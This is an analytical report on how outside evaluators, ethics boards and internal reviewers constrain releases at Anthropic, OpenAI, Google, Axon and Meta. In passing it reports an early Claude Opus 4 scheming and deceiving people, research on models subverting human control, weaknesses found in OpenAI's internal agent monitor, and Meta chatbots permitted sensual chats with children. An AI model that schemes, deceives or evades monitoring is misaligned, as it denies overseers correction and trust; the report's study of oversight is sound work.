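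METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public statement was not false, since Anthropic's best guess was below two, but it left out the uncertainty that readers needed to know about to judge whether the company was about to trigger its own rule.

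METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked with Anthropic's internal data and held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that by October the models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is mostly an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

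### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a company gets out of the same computing power) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were also commercially sensitive.

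The reason is serious, since someone who worries that AI is speeding up AI research should not want to give every laboratory a guide to doing it. It is also convenient for a company preparing to sell shares, as Anthropic was at the time, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Still, Anthropic did not use its power to suppress the bad news. METR published its main conclusions and its criticism of the August report, and it could state where a redaction mattered. But the public lost the means to check METR's judgement, and METR itself thought that readers had to rely on that judgement more than would be ideal.

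The terms of such reviews vary widely. METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Anthropic could have vetoed an October review of another part of its August report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only its internal report, so there was less to redact. Anthropic removed much more from the November assessment, whose reviewers had much deeper access.

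METR takes no payment for this work and is funded by donations, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. An auditor with legal powers could have insisted on completing the check.

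### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced on 16 November 2026, let outsiders from four organisations work inside the company for weeks or months. Each organisation has its own task.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things they will examine: whether training rewards a model for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own monitors may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests catch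 deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

Depending on the task, assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, and may talk to the staff responsible. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains the most detailed published terms. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December and can read models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves each of them beforehand, decides on any request for further access, and pays for their computing but not for their work.

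If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. It can also approach the committee directly. No outside arbitrator is involved, but the committee can halt a release.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the text in advance and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee receives the complete version. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose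 the refusal.

Sam Altman had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, after Anthropic made a similar promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the pledge. Their criticism is reasonable, particularly of the ban on publishing results for internal models. The Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so the public may learn least about the models that most need watching. Still, a committee that can stop a release will receive findings that OpenAI's managers cannot edit, which is more than an ordinary system card provides.

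### Has an outside finding changed a release?

The nearest thing to a clear case dates from May 2025. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived people unusually often, and advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card. It attributed much of the behaviour to the early version being too willing to follow harmful instructions, which later training reduced, and then released the improved model. Apollo's warning may have made Anthropic more careful, but there is no sign that it delayed the launch. Anthropic might have fixed the fault anyway, because a model that obeys harmful instructions is also a bad product.

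Other outside findings have changed documents or security systems. In its review of Anthropic's first risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had relied on a small, poorly designed staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, and it expected Anthropic to revise the text. By then, in May 2026, the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had been on sale for three months. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

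Timing explains part of this record. Reviews that come after a launch cannot delay it, and earlier ones are often rushed. METR, for example, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants assessors to give companies time to fix problems before publishing their findings. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it means the public may learn of a fault too late for it to affect the decision to release.

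Secrecy is also part of the explanation, because a company that postponed a model after a bad review would have little reason to announce it. According to Not For Private Gain, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. The public does not know which models the requests concerned or what prompted them, so an outsider's finding could have played a part.

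## Two outside advisory boards: Google's council and Axon's ethics board

Outside evaluators such as METR mostly measure what a model does. An outside ethics board has the broader job of advising a company on whether to build or sell something at all. Google and Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, each set up such a board in the late 2010s and gave it only advisory power. Axon's board is a much better test of what advice can do, because it lasted four years and reviewed real products, whereas Google's lasted nine days. Axon does not train large general-purpose models, but like the companies that do, it has to decide whether to put risky AI products on the market.

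### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Kent Walker, the executive in charge of Google's global affairs, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that the council would consider some of the hardest questions that arose under Google's AI Principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council was to meet four times in 2019, starting in April. Google also planned to publish a report at the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Google launches global council to advise on AI and tech ethics* (2019).

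The eight members included the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. Two others were more likely to cause controversy, since Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company and Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Walker did not mention any right for the council to see or delay unreleased products. Google also had an internal process that could reach decisions without the outside council. 9to5Google (2019) reported that a "responsible innovation" team assessed projects first, and that a group of senior experts and a council of executives took the difficult cases. Google had already chosen not to offer a product for face recognition, one of the outside council's two example topics.

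Acquisti declined within days, saying this was not the right forum. On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter calling for James's removal. Fortune (2019) reported that they described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". More than 2,400 employees eventually signed the letter. Bryson, who called herself a liberal, thought political diversity on the panel made sense. Google ended the council on 4 April, apparently before it had met. The company said in a note added to Walker's post that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

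The council changed no product decision, so it fails the first part of the test. Within three days, employees with no formal role got more than they had asked for. Google could hardly have removed James without angering conservatives or kept her without angering its staff. Ending the council embarrassed the company, but Google lost no sales over it.

Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions, but it does not seem to have announced another council of this kind. Formal review stayed inside the company. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, later had a Responsibility and Safety Council that recommends whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model.

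### The board that Google promised DeepMind

Google had made a similar promise in 2014, when it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory. DeepMind's founders wanted an ethics board as part of the deal, and Google agreed. Neither company published a list of the board's members or any of its decisions. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who was a member, that the board met only once, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

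The Economist's magazine 1843 reported in 2019 that a legal agreement gave an ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) that DeepMind might build. If so, DeepMind's board had far more formal power than Google's 2019 council, but only over a technology that did not yet exist. No public evidence shows that the board ever influenced a product.

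DeepMind's more useful reviews seem to have been internal. Schuett and colleagues credit its Institutional Review Committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

### What Axon's board could do

Axon set up its AI and Policing Technology Ethics Board in April 2018 to advise on new products, but "not to formally approve" them, according to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). By 2019 it had eleven members, including lawyers, computer scientists and people with backgrounds in policing and civil rights. Axon chose the first members, and the board proposed and approved later ones.

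Like Google, Axon ran into trouble over membership. It had invited civil-liberties and racial-justice advocates, but most declined, partly because members had to sign confidentiality agreements. A coalition of civil-rights groups instead sent the new board a letter, which EFF (2018) published, urging it to declare live face recognition on body cameras unethical in all circumstances. The groups also argued that an ethics process had no legitimacy unless it gave a central role to people from heavily policed communities, as NPR (2018) reported. Axon's board survived this criticism, perhaps because it came from outsiders, whereas Google's critics were employees whom the company needed.

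The board's main advantage was early access to information. The operating principles it drew up at its first meeting were commitments by Axon, including one to involve the board at the earliest stage of a new product. Members considered this essential because a company can change a design cheaply before it has built anything. They complained that Axon filled the first meetings with presentations, and they once heard about a product only shortly before they had to discuss it. But they reported that Axon had never refused them information. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, regularly attended meetings.

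Axon offered each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. It also paid $20,000 to the Policing Project, a centre at New York University that ran the board's meetings and helped write its reports. Few members can have depended on payments this small. The confidentiality agreements constrained them more. Members could talk freely about a product once Axon had made it public, but not while it was in development, and if Axon dropped a product, they could never talk about it.

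### Face recognition: advice that Axon accepted

In its June 2019 report, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour, and a false match is especially dangerous when a police officer acts on it. The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching, which compares a face with a database of known people. It strongly supported software that only finds faces in a video, because police can use it to obscure faces before releasing footage.

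The board left open whether face matching could ever be acceptable, and would reconsider if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well for people of every race and gender. It also wanted no city or state to adopt face recognition without open, democratic debate. Members had considered three of the less controversial uses: identifying a driver who has forgotten their licence, finding missing people, and watching for a few "most wanted" suspects. They found problems with all three, Biometric Update reported.

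Axon accepted the advice. Smith announced that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", citing technical limits and ethical concerns, according to Complex.

The board probably didn't change Smith's mind. Ten months earlier, he had said that face recognition was not accurate enough for police body cameras, according to Biometric Update. Axon also told the board that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product, though they were following the research. Kairos, a face-recognition company, had reportedly refused to work with Axon. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, also held back from using face recognition to identify people proactively with body cameras, even though Axon's board had no influence there.

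Axon also didn't give up much in 2019. NPR had pointed out that live face recognition could help the company sell software subscriptions, a growing part of its business, but a feature that often misidentified people would have been hard to sell. The board probably contributed most by turning the chief executive's opinion into a public commitment with stated reasons and conditions, which made it more awkward to abandon.

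Axon's withdrawal of a software tool for collecting data from social media is a better candidate for a costly concession. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), former members counted the withdrawal among their successes. Axon had apparently built the tool by then, so withdrawing it must have wasted some work. But the members did not say how much Axon might have earned from it, and nobody else seems to have confirmed why the company gave it up.

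They also took credit for Axon's support for laws on licence-plate readers, cameras that automatically record passing cars. The board had called for regulation of the whole industry in its second report, in October 2019, according to The ALI Adviser. A company usually loses less by supporting a law that would also bind its competitors than by giving up a product alone. Axon stayed in this market and launched a new reader in December 2025, as its product manager said in Stanford Law School's *Axon Fusus & Lightpost* (2026).

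### The Taser drone: advice that Axon rejected

In 2021 Axon told the board that it was planning a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. The board spent more than a year on the proposal. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the board's process.

Board members decided to examine only the use they found most persuasive. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so police who face an armed person often use a gun instead. A flying Taser might save that person's life without putting an officer at risk. The board designed a trial limited to such situations. A human would make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. Local legislators would have to approve the drone before police could use it, and Axon could disable it if police misused it.

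In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even this trial, a decision all twelve members found difficult. Police in the United States were shooting and killing more than a thousand people a year, and the minority thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority doubted that the safeguards would hold. The country has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. Many enforce their own rules poorly, and officers dismissed by one agency often find work at another. Research on ordinary Tasers did not settle the matter. One study suggested that when Chicago police got Tasers, their use of force rose by 10% and they fired their guns no less often, although their use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials.

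The members knew Axon might proceed anyway, so they also insisted on controls in case it did. They had begun to write a public report. Less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced a much more ambitious plan. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith said Axon was developing Taser drones for schools and other public places. The drones might wait in the ceiling until a remote operator, guided by the building's cameras, flew them at an attacker. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram its target if the Taser failed.

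The board had never evaluated drones in schools, and for years it had warned Axon against constant live surveillance. Axon told members about the plan only shortly before the announcement. Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board, said in The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), "I begged Rick not to go public". Friedman pointed out that the operating principles required Axon to consult the board first.

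Smith argued that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Many board members thought that Axon was exploiting a tragedy and that the plan was impractical, since mass shooters often wear body armour, which can make a Taser useless.

Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. (Schuett and colleagues put the board's size at eleven, but twelve people voted on the drone.) Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one of the nine had voted for it. This fits the members' own explanation. They had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before, but this time it had also broken its promise to consult them.

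### What stopped the drone

Axon paused the project at about the time of the resignations. The board's vote cannot have been enough to stop it, because Axon announced a bigger version afterward. The resignations are a better explanation, and Friedman and colleagues write that Axon paused in light of them. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, reported instead that Axon dropped its plans for schools first and most of the board left anyway. Both accounts could be right if members told Axon they were leaving before they told the public. The announcement had also alarmed other people, so Axon might have paused the project without the resignations, though perhaps not within four days.

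Axon gave up little by pausing, because it had no Taser drone to sell, and the pause was temporary. By January 2023 Smith was trying to persuade teachers and policymakers to accept armed drones. In July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots for police and military use. Some of these can distract people with a bang as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. That September Axon told The Markup that it was still researching the Taser drone and had none for sale.

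Axon also defended the idea to its shareholders after the Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes nonviolence, asked them to vote to end it. The company estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had analysed. Axon did not share this analysis when The Markup asked about it.

The earlier toy model helps explain why resigning worked better than voting. When a company ignores private advice, outsiders rarely find out, so q, the chance of discovery, is low. Nine experts who resign together raise q to 1. They probably also raise R, the loss from discovery, because customers and staff learn that people who knew the company well have stopped trusting it. Google's employees had a similar advantage because their protest was public and the company could not easily replace them.

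But board members can resign only once. Afterwards they no longer see unreleased products, and the company chooses their successors. A sensible member therefore resigns only over a decision so bad that stopping it, or at least exposing it, is worth losing all future influence. A company that knows this can safely ignore much of the board's advice on smaller matters.

Secrecy rules weaken the threat further. The former members could explain their objections in detail because Smith had announced the drone. Axon had already made public all the product information in their 2023 report. If Axon had developed the drone secretly, the members could still have resigned, but they could not have said much about why without Axon's permission. Axon had agreed to a public report on this project. An advisory board bound by such rules is weakest when the company can keep a project secret, which may be when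 outside scrutiny would be most useful.

Axon replaced the board in September 2022 with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, who advise on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup reported in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led the council, although Axon calls it independent. The Markup found no reports or operating principles from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were no longer there. Axon would not make council members available for interview and did not directly answer whether they were advising on the armed drone. The members may give good advice in private, but a mass resignation would probably do Axon less damage than the old board's did, because the public knows so little about the council's work.

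### Face recognition returns

Axon kept face recognition off police officers' cameras for about three and a half years after the old board collapsed. On 2 December 2025 it announced a trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers wore cameras that could check faces against two watch lists, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. One list had 6,341 people whom the police had flagged for reasons such as violence or risk of escape, and the other had 724 people wanted on serious criminal warrants. The officers did not learn of matches while on patrol, and trained colleagues reviewed them later. Another company, Corsight AI, supplied the software.

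Axon said it had paused facial recognition on body-worn cameras in 2019 but had never ruled it out. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, argued that the technology had since become significantly more accurate and that the rules for its use were clearer. Smith also cited a survey in which 78% of American adults thought it could help find missing people. Smith called the trial research rather than a product launch and said Axon was proceeding with "insights" from its new advisory council, but did not say what the council had recommended.

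The trial does not strictly break Axon's 2019 promise, which covered only sales and only "at this time". It is harder to reconcile with the old board's conditions. One was that the technology should work equally well for everyone, but Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can make it less accurate for people with darker skin. Axon says a person must check every match. Friedman called on the company to publish its evaluations and wanted more evidence that the technology had improved. The watch list of about 7,000 people is also much longer than the small "most wanted" list the board found problematic in 2019.

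The board had also asked for democratic debate. Edmonton's police commission, which oversees the force, reviewed the project in September 2025 and did not object, but Friedman complained that legislators had not deliberated on it. Alberta's privacy regulator received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement and warned that it had not approved the trial. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need approval, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, said in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) that the trial was probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

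The old board had intended to judge for itself when its conditions were met. After 2022, Axon had no such board to consult and could decide on its own that the technology was ready for a trial.

In spring 2026 the Edmonton police still had to report on the trial before taking any further step. In October Axon announced a new body camera, the Body 5, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and room for future AI features. The announcement does not mention face recognition (Axon, 2026). Axon does not seem to have put face matching on sale by early December, although it has dropped its earlier refusal to test the technology on the public.

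Axon's record largely fits the suspicion that it followed the board's advice only when it had little to lose by doing so. It gave up face matching when the technology worked badly and nobody at the company was building it, and returned to it when accuracy had improved and police wanted it. Smith had promoted the drone idea in a 2019 book, and Axon overrode the board's vote against it within three weeks. The face-recognition decision can be read more charitably, because the board had asked for better accuracy, among other things, and Axon waited more than six years for it. Axon could help outsiders choose between these readings by publishing its error rates for different groups of people.

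## Reviewers inside the company: the OpenAI–Microsoft safety board, Meta and interview studies

Members of Axon's ethics board had other jobs, so they could afford to resign. Many people who review AI products for safety or ethics, by contrast, work for the company that makes them. They usually learn about a product earlier than outsiders do, and some products need their approval. But their promotions, budgets and often their access to the product depend on the managers whose work they review.

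### The Deployment Safety Board

By late 2022 OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, an investor that also supplied its computing power. The safety board approved models before release, so it formally had something close to a veto. Little is public about who sat on it or what needed its approval. Its remit seems to have been broad, because the known disputes concern a test in one country, changes to GPT-4 and a new model.

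Two of those disputes came up in *Musk v. Altman*, a spring 2026 trial over Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Musk runs his own for-profit AI company, xAI, as *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) pointed out.

Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk but wanted the company "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". A book by the journalist Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts, also describes this test. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from the book, adds that Altman did not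 tell OpenAI's directors about it. In both accounts, the test went ahead without approval, though they may come from the same people. Microsoft could already run the model, so the requirement for the safety board's approval depended on both companies choosing to follow it.

The second dispute comes from Hagey's book rather than the trial. In winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. It is unclear whether the safety board had refused the other two or had not considered them, and whether OpenAI went ahead with them anyway. If Toner's account is right, the directors were relying on the chief executive to tell them what the reviewers had decided. Sending each decision directly to the directors would have exposed the mistake at once. OpenAI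 has since given at least one group of outside assessors, Transluce, a way to contact a committee of directors directly.

### Mira Murati's testimony

In a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". She made sure the model went through the safety board, to be safe (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

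This is sworn evidence, but it is one person's account. Altman might have misunderstood Kwon. Murati also has a commercial interest, since she left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a rival, Thinking Machines Lab. But she also criticised the directors for dismissing Altman in November 2023, and said that her own complaints were "completely management related".

*Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. If so, Murati's testimony conflicts with the argument of Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, who contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Murati's version is better evidence because she was describing what she herself had done. David Schizer, a governance expert paid by Musk's side, said that directors should not accept the conduct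 Molo described even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was assuming that Molo's facts were true and had no knowledge of them himself.

Altman rejected Musk's broader accusation that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity". He argued that only a for-profit structure could have raised the money OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers also got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Neither reply deals with the safety board, and Altman and OpenAI do not seem to have publicly answered Murati's account in detail.

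If Murati is right, the model got a review it would otherwise have missed, but there is no sign that the review delayed or changed it. The review took place only because a senior executive doubted her boss and knew whom to ask. A junior engineer who heard the same thing from the chief executive would probably have gone ahead. A veto is much weaker if the chief executive can decide which products need approval. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex raised a similar problem, since OpenAI decided for itself which models its extra safeguards covered.

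### Meta's chatbot rules

A review can fail even when the company doesn't skip it. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reviewers approved rules that the company disowned as soon as a reporter asked about them.

In August 2025 Reuters described a document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Meta's staff and contractors used as a guide to how its chatbots were allowed to behave. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. A chatbot could tell a child that they were attractive, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could also argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and could invent damaging stories about living people as long as it said the stories were untrue. According to Reuters' report, as it appeared in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report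 shows*, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

A signature on such a long document does not prove that the ethicist liked, or even noticed, every example in it. The rules also included a statement that they did not necessarily describe ideal answers. Still, a chatbot flirting with a child seems to be one of the examples an ethics review should catch most easily.

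Meta deleted the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters sent its questions and before the story appeared. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the new version. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes temporary measures that Meta announced after the story came out. The company said it would train its chatbots not to flirt with minors or describe self-harm to them, and would keep minors away from chatbots that other users had designed for sexual role play.

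The reporter's questions almost certainly caused the deletion. In the toy model, q, the chance that outsiders notice, was low while the document was internal and rose to 1 when Reuters obtained it. Earlier, gentler pressure had not been enough. For example, US senator Edward Markey had written to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's chatbots in September 2023.

Some of Meta's safety managers had also seen a closely related danger long before Reuters did. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to sell a product that let adults create romantic characters under 18. Antigone Davis, the head of global safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block this. Their messages became public in January 2026 through a court filing by the state of New Mexico, the Philippine broadcaster DZRH reported.

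The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. The evidence about Zuckerberg himself is indirect because, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*, he wrote none of the disclosed messages. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that he opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but also rejected parental controls, which an employee said colleagues had "pushed hard" for. Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking documents". As Meta's opponent in court, the state may have been selective, but the messages still establish that two senior safety managers objected in writing, and they apparently could not stop the product.

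The courts have more power over Meta than its safety managers do. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that in August 2026 a New Mexico judge made the company liable for $567 million on top of a jury's $375 million verdict that it had hidden the harm its apps did to mental health. Those sums concern Meta's apps in general rather than its chatbots, but they suggest how large R, the loss from discovery, can become once a court sets it.

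Meta may also rely less on human reviewers in future. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of product risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. Automation could make routine checks faster and more consistent, but it relies on product teams to describe their own products accurately, and software is unlikely to write a message like Sinha's.

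### What ethics staff can and cannot do

Two interview studies suggest that Sinha's position is common. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). Most worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies, and four were machine-learning workers included for comparison. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies in the United States for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). Half the interviewees worked for social media companies and half for companies that sell to other businesses.

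In both studies, few ethics staff could make product teams do anything. Ali and colleagues heard that product teams were mostly friendly, but people in the later study described turf wars and often had to look for teams willing to work with them. Product managers control the schedule and budget, and their superiors judge them by whether they launch on time and hit their targets. An ethics worker who needs a new dataset or two more weeks of testing has to ask the product manager. A former ethics worker at a large company told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president was willing to let the team get in the way of a launch. One participant in the later study joined an important project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

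Targets cause a further problem, because the costs of caution are much easier to measure than the benefits. An intern at a company that made money from users' attention had to find proof that the company would lose more by leaving its products alone than by adding safeguards that slowed people down. He never saw any. In the toy model, D, the cost of acting, shows up in the quarterly figures, while q × R, the expected loss from not acting, is a guess about the future. A manager who demands firm evidence for both will nearly always choose to launch.

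Reorganisations also weaken ethics staff more than most employees, because ethics staff lack authority and depend on personal relationships. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues separately contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

Ahlawat and colleagues report that ethics staff had a good deal of control over measuring problems, which does not get in a product team's way, but much less over fixing them. At one company, staff built a fairness measure into the standard system for testing product changes, but one of them said that "having people take action on it is another" matter. Several also said that the company had already known about faults that made the news after a generative AI product came out, and had chosen not to fix them first.

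Ethics staff won some arguments. In one case they wanted to restrict sensitive requests to a generative AI product because people might misuse it. The product team refused to limit a feature it was excited to sell, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere in the product. Some companies had compulsory reviews before release, with named people who had to approve each stage. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before launch and leave the rest for later. One participant said that such a review was optional at first, so staff had to go round "banging on virtual doors", and that it became compulsory once senior leaders supported it. These reviews are the best evidence in either study that internal reviewers can constrain a company, although neither study reports what the changes cost or how long they took.

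### Ethics as quality control or legal compliance

Ethics staff who lack authority mostly get their way by presenting an ethical problem as something product managers already care about. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Kate very rarely used words like "fairness" with product teams and told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Others warned about lawsuits. One participant in the later study said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, no amount of disagreement among executives would matter.

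A small addition to the toy model explains why these arguments work. Let B be the money that a company makes or saves by fixing a fault, apart from any scandal or penalty. D is now the cost of the repair, and R is the loss if the fault becomes public or ends up in court. A company that cares only about money fixes the fault when

D < B + q × R

Ethics workers who appeal to quality are arguing that B is large, and those who appeal to the law are arguing that R is large. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gives bad medical answers in one language, and the repair would cost $2 million. If the fault is driving away customers worth $3 million, the repair pays for itself, and the ethics worker only has to point this out. If the language has one-twentieth as many speakers, B falls to $150,000, though the harm to each speaker is the same. The company then repairs the fault only if it expects to lose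 more than $1.85 million through lawsuits or bad publicity.

Participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* described such problems. An engineer wanted to promote better local content to help people take part in civic life, but the product team thought the change too small to affect its main targets. A manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road". Legal arguments can also displace other work. One team was studying how to explain AI decisions to users until its company moved it to compliance.

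A public scandal temporarily gives ethics staff more power, because q is then already 1. Several participants said they could impose changes during a crisis that product teams would normally resist, and some of these changes lasted. Meta's quick retreat after Reuters' questions fits this pattern.

Much of what internal reviewers achieve is therefore useful but does not constrain the company. A repair that pays for itself costs the company nothing overall. If the company acts because of a legal threat, the law is mostly responsible, though the company might not have noticed the threat without its reviewers. Only a compulsory review, or a manager willing to miss a target, is likely to produce an expensive change without legal pressure.

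### How far to trust the interviews

Neither study can establish how often reviewers succeed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of the others declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. This could skew the results either way, because frustrated people may be keener to talk, but people with the worst stories may be the least free to tell them. Ethics workers may also overrate their own advice. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed only ethics workers, so the managers who turned that advice down did not get to explain why, and they may sometimes have been right. Some of the ethics workers themselves thought that product managers should make the final decision, because someone has to weigh a risk against a product's benefits and cost.

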